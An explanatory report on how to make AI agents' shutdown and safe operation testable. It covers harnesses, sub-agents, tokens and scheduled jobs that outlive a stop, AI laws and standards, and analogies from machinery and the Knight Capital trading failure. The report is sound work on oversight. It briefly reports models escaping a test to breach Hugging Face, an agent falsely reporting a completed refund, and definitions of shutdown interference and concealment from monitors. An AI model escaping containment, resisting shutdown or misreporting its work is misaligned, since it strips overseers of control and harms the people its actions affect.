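# Testable shutdown and safe-operation requirements for AI agents under stress

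## What it means to stop an agent, and why a test can miss the failure

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools that act on other systems. It might book travel, change a company's code, answer customers or move money. Because an agent acts on the world, lawmakers, standards bodies and the companies that build agents now demand that it keep within safe limits when conditions are bad and that people be able to stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires that a high-risk system come with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how machines and software stop, Perez (2026) observes that such rules seldom specify who may press the button or what state the system should be in afterwards.

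Neither demand is a test yet, because a test needs an outcome that would count as failure and a way to observe it. A motor is simple to test because the person who switches it off wants it to stop moving and can see whether it does. But an agent works largely by sending requests to other computers, which may keep acting on those requests after the agent has ended.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to act. The harness passes messages to the model, runs the tools the model calls, and can block those calls. Joshi (2026) describes the cycle in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a refund tool with an order number and an amount of $40. The harness checks whether the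 call is permitted and, if it is, runs the tool and includes the result in the next request. The cycle repeats until the work is done or a limit or a person ends it.

When a model appears to send an email, it has only produced a request, as Perez points out, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. Non-compliance means that a model keeps working after a genuine stop signal, whether it refuses, delays or carries on as before. But a non-compliant model can do nothing if the harness no longer runs its calls. Engineers can also withdraw a password, close an account or cut a connection, and these measures work whatever the model writes.

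A side effect is a change the agent makes outside its own conversation, such as a payment, a deleted file or a scheduled job. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, treats a side effect as happening at the commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo the action on its own. Looking up an order and drafting a refund request come before that point, so the harness can safely drop both, but it can't drop a payment that has gone through.

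An agent can also have effects beyond the cycle just described. It can start a sub-agent, a second agent with its own conversation and often its own process, and give it part of the work. It can schedule a job on another system, which will run the job at the set time whether or not the agent still exists. It also holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other systems use to decide whether to accept a request. Many of these are access tokens, which expire after a set time. Until a token expires or its issuer revokes it, any program with a copy can use it.

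Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guidance on trustworthy agents that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a well-trained model does not protect against a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. A tester who examines only the model's replies has therefore examined only one part of the system that needs to stop.

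### An invented example: the refund agent

In this hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to settle refund claims. The figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

The agent reads each claim, looks up the order, decides whether to refund it, and if so calls a tool that sends a refund request to an outside payment provider. It hands some claims to two sub-agents. Together, the three issue 30 refunds a minute, averaging $40 each, so $1,200 leaves the shop's account every minute, or $20 every second. The agent has also scheduled a nightly job to resubmit failed requests. The payment provider accepts a request only with an access token, which is valid for 15 minutes.

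The provider also keeps a ledger of every refund it pays. Neither the agent nor its sub-agents can edit this ledger, so it is an observed channel, meaning a place where side effects are recorded independently of the agent.

Suppose a manager sees refunds going to the wrong customers and presses stop. Her command is the stop signal, an authorised command for the agent to halt. An automatic rule could also send it, for example when refunds pass an hourly cap. The stop deadline is the longest time the shop allows between the stop signal and the agent's last side effect. Each second added to the deadline could cost the shop another $20.

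### Three meanings of "stopped"

The manager wants the refunds to cease. The word "stopped" on her screen may refer to something else.

"Stopped" may mean only that the model or the harness reports a stop, and that report can be false. One of the faults Joshi lists is a message that a command has timed out while the command is still running. "Stopped" can also mean that the agent's process has ended. An engineer can check this from the operating system, and once the process has ended, that particular program will issue no more calls. But the manager needs the side effects to have ceased, so that nothing the agent set in motion will change another system again. Khan argues that operators take a stop to mean that the run will have no further effects once they have seen the stop take hold.

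Refunds can continue even when the shutdown report is honest and the process has really ended. Zhu and Wang (2026) construct such a case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Before the shutdown, an agent's task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit, so all the local evidence indicates that the agent has stopped. But the message is still in the queue, and a worker on another machine picks it up and turns the reservation into a real transaction.

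The refund agent's work could continue after a stop in several ways. Suppose the manager presses stop at four in the afternoon. The agent's last message reads "All refund activity has stopped", and its process exits a few seconds later. The two sub-agents run on other machines and never receive the signal. If their tokens were new at four o'clock and together they kept up the full rate of 30 refunds a minute, they could pay 450 more refunds, worth $18,000, before the tokens expired. The provider may also complete requests it had already accepted without checking the tokens again. That night, the retry job starts on schedule, uses a stored password to obtain a new token, and submits its list.

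The 15-minute token limits what the sub-agents can do, provided they cannot renew it. It does not limit accepted requests or the retry job. Zhu and Wang list many things that can outlive a process and still cause an effect, including timers, retry records, reservations and credentials passed on to others.

Stopping an agent can start new activity. In discussing agents under test, *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. A shop might well have something similar for innocent reasons, such as a watchdog program that restarts the refund agent whenever its signal stops.

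Builders also cannot rely on the software frameworks used to build agents to stop work already under way. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks and reports that stopping such work is mostly cooperative, meaning that the framework passes on a request and the running code has to act on it. Under A2A, a protocol that one agent uses to hand tasks to another, it reports that an agent will try to cancel a task but success is not guaranteed.

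Much of the following table carries distinctions from Zhu and Wang over to the refund agent.

| What the manager can observe | What it establishes | What might still pay a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it has stopped | The model produced that text | The agent itself, and everything it started |
| A sub-agent's acknowledgement of the cancellation | The request arrived, and the sub-agent accepted or attempted it | The sub-agent's work, if the cancellation fails or comes late |
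| The exit of the agent's process | That program can issue no more calls | Sub-agents elsewhere, accepted requests, the nightly job |
| Revocation of the agent's token | The provider rejects new requests that carry it | Accepted requests, other tokens, the nightly job |
| No new refunds in the ledger | No refund has landed so far | Anything due later, including the nightly job |

Even the ledger is evidence only about the past. At half past four it may have had no new entries for fifteen minutes, with the retry job still to run. To claim that side effects have ceased, the shop needs both the ledger and an account of everything still pending. If that account has gaps, Zhu and Wang would call the result "indeterminate", and they would not change it to a success just because time has passed. That seems the right rule for a test as well.

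Lu notes that a shutdown cannot necessarily reverse a change in someone else's system. Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. If the refund agent stops after the provider has paid but before the shop's order record shows the payment, the next person to open the claim may pay it again. These problems motivate the idea of a safe state, a stated condition of the agent and the systems it acts on in which people can leave the agent halted without further harm. For the shop, that might mean that every order record either agrees with the ledger or is flagged for a person to check.

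### Safe operation, the ability to halt, and where they meet

Stress is any abnormal condition in the agent or its surroundings, such as a slow payment provider, false data in an order record, a flood of claims, or a hostile instruction hidden in a customer's message. Safe operation requires the agent to stay within stated limits even under stress. For example, one limit might be that no order is refunded more than the customer paid. To stay within it, the agent may switch to a degraded mode, a restricted way of working for bad conditions, in which it prepares refunds but a person releases them.

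When an agent receives a stop signal, its side effects must cease within the deadline and leave a safe state, however well the agent is working. This requirement is separate from operating safely under stress, and an agent can meet one but fail the other. It might handle a provider outage without a wrong payment and still have sub-agents that nobody can reach, or it might halt promptly every time but pay customers twice whenever the network is slow.

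Perez describes a stop as a fail-safe, a mechanism for when ordinary safeguards have failed. People therefore use it when something has already gone wrong, and the same problem may well interfere with the stop itself.

Suppose the payment provider slows down. The harness waits for a reply, gives up, records the refund as failed and sends it again. The provider later pays both requests. Customers begin to receive double refunds, and the manager presses stop. By then, an unusual number of requests are in flight, the nightly job's list is longer than usual, and the harness may well be in the pause between two attempts. Joshi lists a stop during such a pause among the cases that break stop controls, because the harness treats the interruption as a failure. A common response to a failure is to try again. The provider may also go on to pay requests that the harness has given up on. Khan calls these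 late effects "timeout zombies" when they follow a reported timeout and "cancellation orphans" when they follow a cancellation.

Engineers can put an agent under stress on purpose through fault injection, which means causing errors, delays or false data in a test to see how the system behaves. In a stop test, the stop signal has to arrive while the fault is active. Testing it when the agent is running normally and its provider is fast gives little evidence of whether the agent would stop when a manager needs it to.

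### Failures that raise no alarm

A crashed server is easy to notice because the signs appear as soon as it fails. Pages do not load, requests return errors, and a monitoring program that gets no reply sounds an alarm.

An agent can fail and still report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) begins with an airline agent that tells a customer a refund has gone to their card, although the database shows no such refund. Advani calls this false success, a mismatch between the claim of completion and the actual state of the system. A crash or a refusal leaves the case visibly open, but a false success makes it look closed. The refund agent can also pay the wrong customer. The payment tool then returns "success" because the payment went through, and the agent marks the claim as settled. This is a silent failure: it raises no error or alarm, and it shows only in outputs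 or side effects.

A failed stop can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the shop's tester presses the button, reads "stopped" on the screen and confirms that the process has exited. The test would pass even if both sub-agents were still making payments. A tester who watched the ledger for 20 minutes would catch the sub-agents but miss the nightly job. A tester who used a simulated payment provider with instant replies and no queue would never see a late payment.

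An empty ledger, however, can make a failed stop look successful. If no claims were waiting when the tester gave the signal, no refunds would follow whether or not the stop worked. A control run, the same test without the stop signal, checks whether the agent would otherwise have kept acting. With the refund agent at its usual pace, the ledger should show about 30 refunds in the minute after the signal would have come. If the control run shows none, the empty ledger in the stop test is not evidence that the stop worked.

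The tester also has to check for false stops, which are halts that happen without an authorised stop signal or when no halt was warranted. An agent that shuts down because a customer's message contains the words "stop all refunds" would score well on a test that counted only successful halts.

A stop that passes its test can also fail later. It may go unused for months while the shop changes a password, adds a third sub-agent or moves the retry job to another machine, and any of these changes can break it without a visible sign. Industries with a longer history of safety equipment check for such hidden failures with proof tests, in which they periodically activate a safety function for real.

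## What laws and standards require, and what they leave unmeasured

To fail an agent on a shutdown test, a tester needs a deadline for stopping, a definition of the safe state, and a list of the conditions under which both must hold. Laws and standards on AI rarely supply any of these. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stopping requirement in only seven. Perez counted broadly, including a public authority's power to order a halt as well as a private party's duty to carry one out or to build the means of halting into a system.

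The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, and two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI services. Perez finds that only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a running system. The other four restrict a service or its use, for example by letting a regulator suspend the service. If a regulator closed the shop's refund service to new claims, the agent and its sub-agents could keep processing the claims they already had.

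Under the older Korean act, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister may only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function that no rule had required it to build. Vietnam's law goes further in assigning responsibility by requiring developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also demand a suspension or recall.

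California's act sets an exact time limit, though for a different purpose. If a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the company that licensed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. An auditor could check compliance by comparing two dates. But 96 hours would be far too long to stop the refund agent, which would pay out about $6.9 million in that time.

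### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's stopping duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The refund agent probably falls outside that group, but it can still show what the wording would mean in practice. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. (The payment provider in the refund example is neither.)

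Article 14 covers human oversight. Point 4(e), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

A system that gave its overseers no way to intervene would fail, but the article gives a tester little else to check. It sets no deadline, so it doesn't distinguish a halt after five seconds from one after fifteen minutes. It doesn't specify whether a halt means the end of the model's output, of the process or of the side effects, and Perez notes that the Act nowhere defines a safe state. If the sub-agents kept paying refunds after the agent's process had ended, the provider could still argue that "the system" had halted. Overseers must have these powers only "as appropriate and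 proportionate", and the provider must build measures into the system only "when technically feasible".

Part of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because the same sentence has to cover software that sorts job applications and software that helps run a power grid, and no single stop deadline would suit both. But the Act could have required each provider to state its own deadline. Instead, the provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. If the technical documentation is missing, a regulator can restrict or recall the system, and may find this easier than acting against a system that stops too slowly.

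For safe operation under stress, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system or around it, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If the refund agent paid one customer in a hundred twice during a payment outage, its provider could still claim that the agent was as resilient as possible. A tester would need to know how long an outage the agent must withstand and how many double payments are acceptable.

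Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and Article 13 requires them to tell deployers what level of robustness they tested for. A tester can therefore fail a system for missing its provider's own thresholds. But a provider could set thresholds that are easy to meet, and neither Article 14 nor Article 15 requires a test in which someone presses stop while a fault is active.

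Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think that following those instructions may still create a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Perez calls this trigger "self-judging" because the deployer decides whether its own duty has begun. An auditor could measure how long the deployer took to suspend use after learning of a problem, but the article sets no maximum. The shop might also say it had suspended use once it stopped sending claims to the agent, even if the nightly job was still scheduled. Perez adds that the Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

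These three articles do not yet bind anyone. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

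Harmonised standards could supply the missing figures. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can presume that its system meets the matching part of the Act. The two bodies fell behind the original timetable, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Unless a standard sets a figure for stopping, each provider will choose its own.

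### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law requiring companies to be able to stop a running AI system. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

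The bill would apply to a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The bill would not cover the shop, but it might cover the company whose model the shop rents. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

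Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write rules obliging these companies to maintain four capabilities:

- stopping inference, which means running a model to produce outputs
- ending users' access
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shutting the system down

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup, which resembles a degraded mode. As Anadolu Agency explained in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would have no switch of their own, and the company would carry out any order.

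A tester could check each capability. For instance, a new request to the model should get no answer after inference stops. But the list covers only the model and access to it. If the company behind the refund agent's model stopped inference, neither the agent nor any sub-agent using that model could decide on another refund. Requests already accepted and the nightly job could still go ahead, because neither needs the model.

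The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct by the system would count if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Three other events would count whatever the damage: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system's concealment of its actions or abilities from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

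Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days, but the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". A company whose model blocked a shutdown during a test would not have to report it under the bill. One argument for the exclusion is that a duty to report every failed test could discourage testing. But the exclusion also means that regulators might never see the best evidence about whether a shutdown works.

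The exclusion for red-teaming may even cover the breach that prompted the bill. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) noted that the Hugging Face breach began during a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. The definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models escaped. The revenue threshold would still be a problem, because an unreleased model has no customers.

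The bill sets no time limit for the stop itself. After an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. California's S.B. 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the equally vague word "promptly". At the refund agent's rate, a stop after five seconds would cost $100 and a stop after ten minutes would cost $12,000, and a company might argue that either was as soon as practicable.

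Once the company confirmed the stop, the department would have to verify it by audit, inspection or another forensic review. That would go beyond the AI Act, but the check would come only after a real emergency. The bill doesn't require the company to test the stop beforehand, although the department's rules could.

A violation could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company could avoid liability for a technical defect by correcting it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its shutdown mechanism could therefore leave a defect in place for years without the 30-day period beginning.

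A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. A mistaken order would cause a false stop that lasted until the Secretary or a court reversed the order.

### The case for the bill, the objections and its status

Lieu's argument begins with AI's shift from answering questions to taking actions. In August, Congressman Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quoted his warning that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. The sponsors believe such incidents justify both a duty to be able to stop a system and a clear federal power to order a shutdown.

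Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, disagrees. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he told Reason that the Hugging Face system had by most accounts done what it was directed to do, finding security weaknesses on the way. He thought it very unlikely that the government could use the bill quickly enough to deal with such intrusions. The bill's procedure partly supports his view. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that an incident had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The duty to maintain a stop could still help, because the company could use the stop without waiting for an order.

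Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it. This seems a better argument against a vague minimum than against any minimum. If the rules required only "a capability to shut down", a company could comply with a switch it had never tested under load. If they set a shutdown deadline and required companies to test against it, customers would at least know how quickly a compliant system had to stop.

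Better tests would not answer his other objections. He argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems, and that a government power to switch off a communications technology raises First Amendment concerns. According to *Reason*, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of fears about free speech.

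Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The bill names the official and lists the triggering events, but it is weakest on what the switch would shut off. An order to "shut down" a model does not settle what should happen to work its agents have already started elsewhere.

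In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) listed a kill-switch requirement among the proposals circulating in Congress but reported no clear consensus on which ideas would be included in a final law.

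### Standards, principles and company rules

Voluntary technical standards are more relevant to testers. ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, a specification from two international standards bodies, covers controllability, the ability of a person or another system to intervene in how an AI system works. Its published scope includes observing the system's state, moving it from one state to another, and handing over control, including the cost and uncertainty of the handover. The scope also includes approaches to verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use).

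IEEE 7009-2024 is an engineering standard for fail-safe design. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well an autonomous system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Both documents can help an organisation plan a test, but neither scope includes a deadline for stopping an agent. The shop would still have to decide how many seconds of refunds it could tolerate.

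The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research, and a companion report covers managing the risks of agents. Interruptibility is the eighth of the companion report's ten principles and is listed under operation and monitoring, not testing and deployment. The companion report draws on the practices of leading developers. It notes that the principles differ in maturity and that work on systems of several agents is among the least settled, which is a serious gap for the refund agent and its two sub-agents. Bengio and colleagues describe the consensus as a scientific document, not a policy document, so it does not require companies to pass any test.

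Perez finds little about stopping a running system in the safety policies of three leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The policies set conditions for delaying development or withholding a release, but none makes the ability to interrupt a system while it runs a design requirement.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, an internal rulebook, comes closest to requiring a stop deadline. Microsoft teams must describe how they would return a system to an earlier version and how they would turn features off, and state how long each change would take to reach all endpoints (every place the feature runs). If a team writes "ten minutes", a tester can turn the feature off and check whether any endpoint still offers it after ten minutes.

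The rule still lets the team choose the number, so writing "six hours" would also comply. The number also covers only the off switch, and requests already accepted could still produce refunds afterwards. But the rule shows that even a very general standard can require a figure. A version for agents could require a figure for the time until the last side effect, under stated faults.

The table compares the main instruments on the points a tester would need. Its last column covers both tests before use and checks after an order.

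| Instrument | Deadline given | Safe state defined | Stress conditions named | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | None | Required but not defined | Foreseeable misuse, in general terms | Yes, against the provider's own thresholds |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None for a stop | No, though it mentions fail-safe plans | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, without amounts | Yes, against the provider's own thresholds |
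| AI Act, Article 26(5) | None for the suspension | No | None | No, only monitoring by the deployer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | "As soon as practicable" for confirming an order | No | None | Only a check after an order, unless the rules add more |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 96 hours to revoke a licence | No | None | None for a stop |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 (voluntary) | None in its scope | Scope includes system states, without fixing a safe one | Uncertainty while control changes hands | Offers approaches to verification |
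| IEEE 7009-2024 (voluntary) | None in its scope | Scope fixes no particular state | None in its scope | Offers test procedures |
| Microsoft's 2022 standard (internal) | Each team states its own | No, though teams must describe a rollback plan | None attached to the stated time | None attached to the stated time |

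## How machinery, process plants and electronic trading make a stop testable

Engineers who design factory machines, chemical plants and trading systems have had to specify what must stop, how fast, in what order and under what load. Testers can check a system against these details, which AI laws leave out.

### Machines: when the power goes off

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for the company's robot arms. In a category 0 stop, the arm loses power at once. In a category 1 stop, the control system brings the arm to rest and then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, the control system also brings the arm to rest but leaves the power on. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, according to the trade magazine Control Design.

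Cutting the power sooner can make a stop less safe. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as possible, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can leave its programmed path. It could then hit something it would otherwise have missed. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stops. Other machines coast after losing power, so Schneider Electric tells users of its drives to keep people away until the motion ends.

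The designer therefore chooses a stop category by assessing the machine's risks. A tester can then measure how long the machine takes to stop after the signal, how far it travels, and how far it strays from its path, and check whether the power is off at the end.

The categories can be applied loosely to the refund agent if its access tokens take the place of electrical power.

| Category | The machine | The refund agent | Main danger for the shop |
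|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Loses its tokens and processes at once | A payment goes through but the order record does not show it |
| 1 | Comes to rest under control, then loses power | Finishes updating its records, then loses its tokens | The agent takes too long or never finishes |
| 2 | Comes to rest under control and keeps power | Pauses and keeps its tokens | A sub-agent that missed the signal can still pay |

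A category 1 stop suits the shop best if the agent finishes its records, but the shop needs a time limit after which it revokes the tokens even if the agent hasn't finished. Schneider Electric similarly describes the controlled braking in a category 1 stop of its drives as "not safety-relevant", so a designer who needs a guaranteed stop has to rely on something else, such as the removal of power that follows.

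ISO 13850 adds rules for the emergency stop, the red button or pull-rope that people use when they see danger, and a tester can check each rule with a yes or a no. The drive maker Kollmorgen explains that one person must be able to trigger the stop by hand. The stop must be category 0 or 1, because category 2 would leave the power on. Resetting the button must not restart the machine. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition, also lists provisions for testing the device and for preventing people from pressing it by accident.

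According to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, the regulations do not treat the stop button as a primary means of reducing risk. Even with an excellent stop button, a saw still needs a blade guard, and the refund agent would still need limits on what it can pay.

A working stop button can also go unused. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a subway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A test that starts timing when someone presses the button would not have detected this failure.

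### Process plants: how long there is before harm

A chemical plant cannot always be shut down by cutting its power. Perez classes its shutdown as "sequenced", meaning that the steps have to happen in the right order.

Cutting all the power to a chemical process can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. For example, two chemicals may react in a tank and give off heat, while a pump circulates cooling water around the tank and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump and stirrer stop but the reaction continues. The mixture heats up and the pressure rises until a relief valve vents the vapour or the tank bursts.

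A safer shutdown closes the valves that feed in chemicals, keeps the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then turns off the rest. Designers also choose the position each valve takes if its power fails. A feed valve should usually close, and a cooling-water valve should usually open. A tester can trigger the shutdown and check the order of the steps and the final position of every valve. "Safe state" therefore has a definite meaning here, which the AI Act does not give it.

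The deadline comes from the hazard. Engineers estimate the process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it will cause if no protective system acts. Suppose that a feed valve sticks open and the tank would burst 120 seconds later. A common rule of thumb gives the protective system half of that time, here 60 seconds, since the pressure may go on rising for a while after the feed stops and the estimate itself may be wrong. If the sensor takes 10 seconds to register the problem and the controller takes 2 seconds to react, a backup valve has 48 seconds to close. A valve that closes in 55 seconds fails the test, although it works. (Engineers also set a limit on how often the shutdown may fail when the plant needs it.)

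The shop could derive its stop deadline in the same way. Suppose it can tolerate $6,000 in wrong refunds from a single fault. In the worst case, every refund after the fault is wrong, and at $20 a second the losses reach that limit in 300 seconds. If an alarm takes two minutes to reach the manager and she takes two minutes to decide, refunds must stop within 60 seconds of her stop signal.

That figure rules out some designs, such as waiting for the 15-minute tokens to expire. Cutting the alarm delay from two minutes to one would double the time available for the stop itself, and may be much cheaper than building a faster stop.

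### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Electronic trading is a closer match for AI agents because a faulty trading program causes no visible damage, and an exchange will carry out its mistaken orders like any others. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program sent mistaken orders from Knight Capital, a broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

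Knight used a program called SMARS to split a customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and send these to exchanges. SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg, which used a counter to track the shares traded and stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran after that, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing switched the feature on.

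In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the Power Peg code.

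The first warnings came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer parent orders, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per parent order.

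Senior staff saw a large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped new orders once the account exceeded that limit. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alerts about the firm's exposure. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the earlier version contained the fault, and incoming orders now activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Returning to an earlier version is still a sensible first response to many software faults, and Microsoft,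 in its internal standard, asks its teams to plan for it.

The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. Knight was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight settled the SEC's case for $12 million (SEC, 2013).

The SEC thought that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event, and that a retest in 2005 could have found the missing counter. It also criticised Knight's earlier reviews for largely listing existing controls and confirming that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so the reviews could not reveal that a control was missing. A tester who checks only the refund agent's existing stop button would make the same mistake.

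### The EU's trading rules

The EU now requires trading firms to have much of what Knight lacked. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade using algorithms. Article 12 requires each firm to have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues as an emergency measure. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

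*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), answers a firm's question about whether the duty to have a kill function means having a single button for every system. It describes the duty by its result, the ability to cancel any or all outstanding orders at once. This is easy to test. A tester places orders on several simulated venues, uses the kill function and counts the orders that remain. If the tester cancels only one algorithm's orders, the others should remain.

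Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel orders "immediately" but sets no limit in seconds. It covers only unexecuted orders, so it could not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. Cancelling orders also does not prevent a program from sending new ones. Article 14 covers that by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to test its continuity arrangements every year.

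Article 10 requires a firm to test its systems once a year with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume in that period. The test covers the controls in Articles 12 to 18 as well as the trading programs, so the kill function has to withstand the load too. Such a test could expose a weakness like the one in Knight's monitoring tool, which lagged when trading was heavy.

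If the shop's busiest rate in the past six months were 30 refunds a minute, the same rule would require a test at 60. The multiple is somewhat arbitrary, and a runaway program could exceed it. A test at double volume might also miss other kinds of stress, such as false data in an order record or a late reply from a payment provider. But firms and regulators can calculate the required rate from records, which they can't do with the AI Act's phrase "as resilient as possible".

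Firms must run these tests away from their live systems. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after the market opened on Monday.

Several other articles give a tester something definite to check:

- Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds of the event (Article 16).
- After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on (Article 15).
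- A firm must compare its own logs with the records of trading venues and other outside parties, in real time if they supply the data in real time (Article 17).

The comparison of logs is particularly useful for silent failures, and the shop could make the same comparison with the payment provider's ledger.

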